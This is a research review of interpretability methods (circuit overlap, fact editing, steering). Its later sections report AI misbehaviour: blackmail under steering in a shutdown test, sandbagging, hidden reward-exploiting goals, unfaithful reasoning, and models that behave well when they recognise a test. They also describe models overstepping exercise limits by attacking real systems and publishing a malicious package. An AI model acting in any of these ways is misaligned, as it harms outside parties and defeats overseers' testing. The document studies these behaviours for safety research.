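GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only about half the time. The S-inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This confirmed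 prediction is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the number of shared heads. But the researchers had to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colours themselves, so the experiment shows what this part of the circuit can do when given the right signal, which the model does not produce by itself.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies more similar tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, all three circuits include a head that links neighbouring members of a sequence, one that passes this information to the last token, and one that attends to the latest member and promotes its successor. Removing any one of these heads lowered the circuit's logit difference by 28 to 73 percent, depending on the task.

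Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, where they also tested arithmetic. When they ablated the heads in any of the three sequence circuits, the model got 92 to 100 percent of two-digit additions and subtractions wrong, compared with 20 to 33 percent when they ablated random sets of heads. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits.

If circuits are modules, we should also be able to combine them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as copying it, reversing it or writing it twice. They found a circuit for each edit, then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every node in either one. Neither the circuit for writing a string twice nor the one for reversing it could "echo" a string, which means writing it with the last symbol repeated once. The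 merged circuit echoed strings with 78 percent accuracy. Another merged pair reached 33 percent on a task that moves the first symbol to the end.

When the researchers merged the circuit for reversing strings with the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols, accuracy at reversing strings also fell from 96 to 45 percent. Mondorf and colleagues see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. A simpler explanation is that merging restores more of the full model, which can already echo strings with over 95 percent accuracy. Adding random nodes to a circuit would help distinguish between these explanations.

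Their results also show that overlap is a poor guide to function. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more nodes than most pairs did, but they were worse than other circuits at one another's tasks. A circuit's score on a second task also depends on which tokens are counted. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task, where most of the output is the same as in copying, but only 0.01 on the tokens that differ between the two tasks.

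Two tasks may also share parts just because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected the model's output on prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks have "yes" or "no" answers, so the comparison could not distinguish heads that process the evidence from heads that produce the answer.

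### Needed for one task or for all of them

Li and Subramani object that the studies of names and colours, number sequences and string edits do not establish why two circuits share a part. The tasks may use the same algorithm, or the model may need that part for every task. To tell these cases apart, they compared six tasks, some of them unrelated: two-digit addition, logical expressions, choosing the right name, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

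For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every part of the model and took the top 10 percent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, first treating whole heads and MLP blocks as the parts, then single neurons.

They checked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur from prompt to prompt. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ the circuit for the task, then

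$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also checked whether it is specific. Let $d(A, S_B)$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls when researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks,

$$\text{specificity gap} = d(A, S_A) - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} d(A, S_B)$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The table gives the median reuse, the average gap and the average necessity, the score that compares a circuit with a matched random set.

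| Parts and method | Reuse | Specificity gap | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

For the circuits in the first row, ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. These circuits would still pass the usual tests, because their parts recur on nearly every prompt and ablating them does far more damage than ablating random parts.

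Part of this result follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits have about 24 parts each, almost all of them MLP blocks. Setting nearly every MLP block to zero would presumably ruin performance on any task, so no such circuit could look specific. But the average gap was also below 3 points in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain more heads than blocks. The RelP circuits of heads and blocks are harder to interpret, because ablating them did little more damage than ablating random parts.

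Li and Subramani also ablated only the parts of a task's circuit that were not in another task's circuit. Removing these parts for addition destroyed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so they were fairly specific. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared parts reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of the heads mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text. Another attends to whatever the task requires, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence about a gift. Such a head is useful for many tasks, so finding it in a circuit for addition reveals little about how the model adds.

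### Neurons and features

Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons does much more damage than ablating another task's, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. The reuse figure may exaggerate this problem, because the top 10 percent includes at least 22,900 neurons for each prompt, and many of them probably have tiny effects and enter the list by chance. The few neurons that do recur still have a necessity of about 0.5.

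The task with Mary and John was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. The model still chose the right name every time after they ablated the 256 features that recurred across prompts, but the probability of that name fell drastically when they ablated each prompt's own most important features. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts would therefore preserve the features that matter least for the choice.

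Learned features did not avoid the trade-off on the other measures either. Feature circuits in this model were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits and about as specific. They were somewhat more consistent, with average reuse of 17.3 percent compared with 9.4 percent for neuron circuits, but still far less consistent than circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

### The method can matter more than the task

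Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the attribution method would therefore usually alter the circuit more than changing the task from addition to science questions.

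This makes it risky to treat the output of one method as the model's circuit for a task. It also means that a figure such as Merullo and colleagues' 78 percent needs a comparison with unrelated tasks. They provide one, noting that the known circuit for completing a range of years shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the circuit for names in GPT-2 small. They also base their case for a shared mechanism on what the heads do, which they tested by intervening. The EAP-IG circuits overlap largely because they contain the same MLP blocks, and nobody has shown that these blocks do the same job in each task.

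Li and Subramani suggest a more charitable reading of their results, in which a model need not have a separate mechanism for each task that researchers name. Training may favour general operations, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the text, and reusing them may help models cope with new inputs. On this view, researchers should study the shared parts in their own right. A few mechanisms might still explain many behaviours, but to learn what distinguishes one behaviour from another, researchers would also have to find out how the model combines them.

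The experiments cover short tasks with definite answers and models of at most 4 billion parameters. Larger models may have enough capacity to form circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Many researchers want to find a mechanism so that they can change it. Lan et al. and Li and Subramani both warn that changing a circuit's parts may have side effects if those parts also serve other behaviours. Ablating a block gives only a rough estimate of the size of these effects, because a small edit to the block's weights may affect only some inputs.

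A more basic problem is that the place where a model stores a fact may not be the best place to edit it. Meng and colleagues relied on their patching results to design ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one early-middle MLP block. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between patching results and editing success fact by fact. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they measured how strongly patching pointed to each of several layers. They then used ROME at each of those layers to replace the fact with a false one, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

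If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, they scored the edit as

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

so that 1 is complete success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that patching located there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

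ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so little variation was left for patching to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the layer alone explained much less of the variation, 58.5 percent on average, and patching still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

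They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Suppose the layer that stores the university's location adds 3 to the logit for "Spain", and a later layer normally adds nothing. An edit that makes the later layer add 8 to the logit for "Sweden" will change the answer, even though the earlier layer still stores the original fact. Patching can therefore correctly show where the model stores a fact without showing where an edit would work best.

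The reverse inference is also unreliable. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method uses probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and adds a steering vector to each. With the original vectors, steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones, which seems to show that the model represents truth in the selected heads.

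Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected 16, and about as well as training the output weights of all the attention layers. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Editing a single head was enough for five of them, none of which had stood out in the probes. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be connected to the knowledge stored in the model. But a successful edit does not establish that connection, because training can add the desired behaviour in a part of the model that previously had nothing to do with it.

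### When localisation does help

An edit can change a model's answer to one prompt while another prompt still retrieves the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore used stricter tests than checking whether the answer changed. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays, restricting training to different parts of each model. They then asked for the same facts in multiple-choice form. They also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether the models recovered the other half.

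Choosing parts by their effect on the output, as Meng and colleagues had done, often worked no better than training the whole model. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues had more success choosing the MLP layers that add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, which they located by using probes to see where the sport first becomes easy to read. Edits to these layers did better on both tests and harmed the model's other abilities less.

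Their explanation is that the model recalls a fact in stages. Some layers look up the sport, and later parts extract it and turn it into an answer. Patching that measures only the final output tends to favour the later parts. An edit there can stop the model from giving the answer in one format, but the sport remains in the residual stream, so the model can still retrieve it for another kind of question. An edit to the lookup stage changes what every later part receives.

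This result is encouraging for circuit analysis because the useful information was the role of each part, which a ranking by importance does not provide. However, the researchers had to identify the lookup layers by hand, and a fact about an athlete is simple to look up. The result also shows that edits to shared parts can be precise. An MLP layer holds many facts, yet training it on a few of them caused fewer side effects than spreading the same change over the whole model.

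### Directions as a finer target

Li and Subramani say that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions, such as steering. Two behaviours could pass through the same MLP block but depend on different directions in its output.

Directions can overlap too. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of several categories of refusal, such as harmful requests or requests for copyrighted text, they found the two directions that best captured how activations differ between matched prompts. They then removed those directions and measured how the model's preference for refusing over complying changed in every category.

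Removing one category's directions often changed the other categories by a similar amount. Removing category A's directions could also change category B a lot even when removing B's hardly changed A. Overlap between the directions helped identify which pairs of categories might interact but did not reliably predict how strongly. Effects tended to be larger when the removed directions were close to those that track the model's final decision to refuse or comply.

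These categories are a hard test of specificity because they all end in the same decision. The directions that Sharma and colleagues removed still included whatever the categories share in making that decision, so some spillover was to be expected. Removing directions is also a stronger intervention than adding a modest steering vector. Their results show that a researcher who wants to change how a model handles one kind of request should measure the effect on the others, though they do not show that steering refusal would disturb an unrelated ability such as arithmetic.

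## Circuits and interventions applied to alignment-relevant behaviour

Hase and colleagues found that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where the model stores it. Similarly, in studies of alignment-relevant behaviour, an intervention can change a behaviour without explaining it. This may not matter to a developer who wants a classifier to ignore gender, as long as the intervention works. But an auditor who sees a model behave well in a test needs to know why, and finding an intervention that makes it behave badly may not reveal the reason.

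### A classifier with two possible reasons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could score just as well on that data by learning gender as by learning profession. The researchers point to a similar worry about training with human feedback, where an overseer's approval and the behaviour the developer wants may predict the reward equally well.

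The usual remedy is to collect examples that separate the two signals, such as biographies of male nurses. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), does without them:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person look at what activates each feature and which tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
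3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same ambiguous data.

The search returned 67 features in a classifier built on Pythia-70M, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. In a classifier built on Gemma 2 2B, they removed 43 of 46. They then tested both classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the classifier's output matched the person's profession, the percentage in which it matched their gender (ideally 50), and the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

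| Measure | Original | Random features removed | SHIFT | SHIFT, then retrained | Concept bottleneck | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 83.3 | 93.0 |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 49.4 |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 67.7 | 91.9 |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 95.0 |
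| Gemma: gender | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma: worst group | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, which is the best result one could expect. The retraining data included only male professors and female nurses, yet retraining did not bring the bias back.

The researchers could not run the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the bias, removing these helped much less in Pythia and made Gemma slightly worse, since the same neurons also carried information about profession. However, they counted any entry of an activation vector as a neuron, including entries of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues later found that using such entries makes circuits larger than necessary, so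 this comparison is unfair to true MLP neurons.

SHIFT uses only the list of 67 features, which a person judges one at a time. It does not use the connections between them, although Marks and colleagues describe the features as a circuit. The concept bottleneck in the table achieved most of the same improvement without a circuit, by training a classifier only on how similar the model's activations are to a set of concept vectors. SHIFT's advantage is that nobody has to name the unwanted signal in advance. This experiment tests that advantage only weakly, because the researchers who judged the features had built the gender cue into the data themselves and would have found an unexpected cue harder to recognise.

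### Wrong answers under stated harmful intent

A model may give a wrong answer because it cannot produce the right one or because it is withholding it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), informal notes that the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, reports a case of withholding. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance level.

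The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the stated intent changes which option the model represents as correct, but a feature for "correct answer" still fired more strongly on the right option in 93 percent of cases. The second was that the attention heads that normally select an answer still pick the right option and a later part of the model switches it, but the heads often did not attend mainly to the right option. The third, which remained possible, was that something interferes with the heads' attention.

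An attribution graph could not have shown this, because it holds the attention weights fixed. The researchers instead divided each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream at the destination is a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and the stream at the source a sum with strengths $b_j$ and directions $e_j$, then, leaving out constants and reconstruction errors,

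$$\text{attention score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q d_i)^\top (W_K e_j)$$

On an ordinary question, a query feature for needing an answer combines with the "correct answer" feature to raise the score of the right option. When the user states a harmful purpose, a query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" also activates. It combines with features that detect harm and lowers the score. In one of the answer-selecting heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

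Suppose the right option gains 3 points for being correct and loses 2.5 for looking harmful, while the wrong option has 1 point. The head then attends more to the wrong option, by 1 to 0.5. The account predicts three ways to repair this:

| Intervention | Right option | Wrong option | What happened in Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "refuse and redirect" | 3 | 1 | accuracy rose to 93% |
| Strengthen harm detection on the wrong option | 0.5 | −1.5 | accuracy rose to 81% |
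| Suppress harm detection on the right option | 3 | 1 | no consistent recovery |

The third result does not fit. Anthropic suggests that the model may detect harm through many features across several layers, so suppressing one is not enough. Anthropic adds that "refuse and redirect" also interacts with parts of the activations that its features do not capture.

Suppressing one feature was enough to control the behaviour. That result alone doesn't rule out a late switch, since a refusal feature could also act late in the model. The attention patterns are evidence against a late switch, as is a narrower experiment in which the researchers suppressed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads and got the same recovery. The explanation remains incomplete, but it goes well beyond the fact that suppressing one feature restores the right answers.

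Before its final stages of training, the model was unaffected by the harmful statements and still scored 100 percent. The researchers do not know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended one that already existed. They found signs of similar interactions when users list medical symptoms and the model redirects them to a doctor.

### Reasoning and goals that the output conceals

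Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to check a model's written reasoning in their 2025 study that traced the Dallas prompt. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to do a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute by itself, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to confirm the user's answer. In the graph, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to check, but wrote its steps as if it had calculated the cosine first.

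Another case in that study involved a version of the model trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. Features related to those flaws were active on the tokens that mark the assistant's turn, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the flaws. These features contributed to odd additions the model made to its answers.

In both cases the graph showed a route from a particular cause to a particular piece of text, which neither the output nor a single steering experiment would have provided. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and recognising a known goal in a graph is easier than finding an unknown one.

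### Telling similar features apart

An auditor who searches a large dictionary for a worrying concept may find a dozen features with nearly the same label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), another set of preliminary notes, gives a harmless example. When a prompt asks for the colour of grass, two features of a cross-layer transcoder both fire on "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one leaves the answer unchanged, but suppressing the other changes it from "Green" to "Red".

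The researchers explained the difference by examining which later features each one feeds. They ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how the two features fire together on ordinary text, which discounts connections that are only interference. Feature A mainly feeds features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. Feature B feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". If this explanation is right, feature A should matter when a question asks for a code, and suppressing it did change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue.

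They then tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. If the right feature comes in position $r$ out of $n$, its normalised rank is

$$\frac{r - 1}{n - 1}$$

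so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, a rank of 0.446 means the right feature is in position 2.3 on average, and 0.355 means position 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. This is a modest gain on a small test. It is more striking that the usual descriptions help so little, because most feature labels are based only on them. A label can accurately describe when a feature fires without explaining much about what the feature does.

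Anthropic applied the same idea to a well-known test of misbehaviour. In the test, an AI assistant discovers that a person plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the assistant could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers had found several features related to desperation. Most of them fed into features for discussing desperation, and one fed into features for acting on it. Steering towards that one made the model blackmail the person, while steering towards the others had no effect.

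The other desperation features are useful controls because they make it less likely that any steering of this kind would have produced blackmail. Like steering experiments in general, this one does not show that desperation causes blackmail in an unsteered model. Haiku 4.5 normally treats the scenario as a test, so the steering might also have worked partly by weakening that recognition, and the change in behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

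### Steering against awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in safety tests only because it recognises them, and Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Anthropic found no misaligned responses in its safety tests before release, but in more than 80 percent of cases the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. When Anthropic steered against the model's internal representations of being tested, measured misalignment rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent, according to the system card, the company's published report on the model.

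This is close to the experiment the auditor would want to run. It used plain steering vectors, without an account of how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its subsequent behaviour. The rise is evidence that the score of zero depended partly on the model's internal state during the test, but weaker evidence that the relevant part of that state was awareness of the test.

In a replication, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, steered GLM-5, an open-weight model, in the blackmail scenario using vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. They also made control vectors from pairs of prompts unrelated to testing, such as sentences about where a book is placed. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the control vectors changed the rate of blackmail just as much as the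 vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness.

Suppose, for example, that a model refuses to blackmail whenever some internal total exceeds 5. Recognising a test adds 3 to the total, and disapproval of blackmail adds 4. A vector that removes the recognition lowers the total to 4, so the model blackmails. An unrelated vector that happens to weaken the disapproval by 3 has the same effect, so blackmail rates alone can't distinguish the two vectors. A more informative measure is how much larger the intended vector's effect is than that of control vectors of the same strength, and in GLM-5 the difference was apparently close to zero. This doesn't show that Sonnet's result was an artefact, since the two models may differ, but the 8 percent figure needs such a comparison before anyone reads it as Sonnet's true rate of misbehaviour.

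In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, whose summary describes Sonnet's results, researchers approached the problem differently by building a model whose behaviour in real use was known. They trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Adding a steering vector suppressed this habit and made the model write code as if it were deployed. Because the researchers know how the model behaves in real use, they can check that steering produces that behaviour and not just any change. By contrast, nobody knows how Sonnet would behave in a real blackmail scenario. The type-hint model may also be easier to steer than one whose awareness of tests arose by itself, because researchers taught it the habit.

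Even a vector that reliably changes behaviour may not represent what its name suggests. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts that differ in whether a human or an automated system will evaluate the answer. Steering towards the automated grader made a model behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage. This may be because the model behaves worse when it expects a machine to grade it, or because the vector mainly moves the model away from the idea that a person will review its work. A follow-up analysis found that the vector pointed in a similar direction to others about grading, perhaps because all of them include a general sense that a grader is present. It also found that steering towards a human grader reduced misalignment. The effect on behaviour is fairly clear, but the researchers could not determine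 from it which idea in the model was responsible.

Developers have continued to use steering as a check. In a later system card, Anthropic applied it to automated behavioural audits, tests of deception and flattery, and questions about biology. Anthropic also tried to estimate how often the model was aware of being evaluated but did not mention it. Steering needs less justification as a stress test than as an explanation. If mild steering produces misbehaviour, the developer learns that the good behaviour in the test was fragile, even without knowing what the steering changed.

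### Concealed ability or real weakness

In an auditing game, one team trains models with properties it knows, and a second team is tested on whether it can identify those properties without knowing how the models were trained. In an earlier game, auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) built on that design by adding harmless decoys, so that auditors would also be penalised for false alarms.

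Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous skills, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In the main game, the first team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, to show it had the ability. The other three models were benign, and could not score more than 5 points below the model they came from. The team also gave models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

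The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly judging all three benign models to be sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model benign.

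The probes did better than reading transcripts, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many of the tests. But they also raised false alarms on benign models with quirks such as using double negatives. The auditors struggled to calibrate and validate the probes, so they did not know when to trust the results. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes for sandbagging itself. These looked promising, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

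Training worked better. Every sandbagging model recovered its full ability when the auditors fine-tuned it on a single correct answer from the test. But some benign models improved too, so if a model's score rises from 40 to 60 percent after such training, it may have stopped hiding an ability or it may have learned something from the example. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

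That is good enough for a developer who only wants to measure a dangerous ability, since they can train the model first and test it afterwards without finding out whether it was hiding anything. Judging whether the model is trustworthy does require finding that out, because a model that hid one ability may be hiding others. The same training failed when the demonstrations came from a different test, so it removes only the concealment that the auditor has thought to look for.

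The harmful-intent study's researchers were better placed than the auditors in the game to distinguish concealment from weakness. They knew what triggered the wrong answers, so they could compare each question with and without the trigger. They also had a feature that still marked the right option when Haiku chose the wrong one. The auditors did not know the passwords. A feature for "correct answer" might have helped them, but they would have had to validate it on models whose training they knew nothing about.

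The game had only one team of auditors, and the sandbaggers in the main round were all based on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that reason their way to sandbagging, because they don't need to write out a plan, but their sandbagging may also be easier to remove. None of the methods in the timed rounds traced a circuit, so the result shows that probes failed under adversarial conditions. It doesn't show how well a full mechanistic analysis would have done.

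### Evidence from real incidents

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to find data hidden on a target machine. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

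The investigators wanted to know whether this was what the model represented internally. They used two tools, neither of which traces a circuit. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

The written reasoning for 234 of Mythos 5's actions explicitly described the environment as simulated, but in 44 of these cases (19 percent) the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real. Words of doubt such as "probably" were also slightly more prominent in the template lens when the model described the environment as simulated, at 11.6 percent of token positions compared with 8.2 percent in matched text. The investigators then examined 2,430 answers the model gave them describing its actions as harmless, and found stable signs of rationalisation in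 103 (about 4 percent).

Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. NLA descriptions can contain made-up details. In the last result, the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text rather than indicate rationalisation. A comparison from another incident helps a little to distinguish the two. In an unreleased research model, the signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. The investigators found no reliable sign of them in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

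Like any probe, these readouts may show that a model represents doubt, but not that the doubt affects what it does. To test that, researchers would have to strengthen the doubt with control vectors like those used on GLM-5 and see whether the model stopped.

The investigators got their clearest causal evidence by taking a transcript up to a chosen point, editing the evidence in it, and rerunning the model many times from there. When they added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, the share of runs in which the model noted that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Only an unmistakable statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to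 publish instead.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The same kind of experiment showed what the model's behaviour depended on.

| Change to what Opus 4.7 read | Runs in which it acted against the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
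| An instruction from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a difference, but evidence that the target was real made almost none. With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining actions only read data. A reminder of the exercise's scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90 percent of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

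These experiments apply the logic of patching to the model's input. They identify which information the behaviour depends on, but they don't show which parts of the model process it. That is enough to decide how to word a warning to Opus 4.7. The experiments can't establish whether Mythos 5's talk of a simulation was sincere, and although the internal readouts might have, they were too weak to settle the question. Anthropic places more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them, even though both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately.

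Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which this time had enabled internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. If a model's stated belief that it is in a test has so little bearing on what it does, the belief is a poor excuse for the behaviour. They recommend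 that evaluators count such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated.

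## From explaining one behaviour to claiming that a system is safe

Suppose researchers have worked out why a coding assistant tells its user the truth about whether its program passed the tests. They found an internal estimate of whether the program works, and when they reverse the estimate, the assistant's report reverses too. The developer would like to conclude that the assistant will not deceive its users. That conclusion needs five premises:

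1. The explanation is correct on the inputs that the researchers tested.
2. No other mechanism in the model also controls the report.
3. The explanation holds on new inputs, including tasks on which the assistant works alone for hours.
4. The behaviours that researchers have explained include all those that matter for safety.
5. The explanation still holds after further training.

Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 59 percent sure that all five are true, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

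### Objections and replies

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still misdescribe the model, as the circuits that pruning built for a nonsense task did. Leo Gao (2025) writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so the field has to use weaker ones. The best reply is to test an explanation in a way that doesn't rely on a faithfulness score. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, suggest using the explanation to find a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. If the change works as predicted, this supports the explanation only for prompts like those tested, but the first premise requires no more than that.

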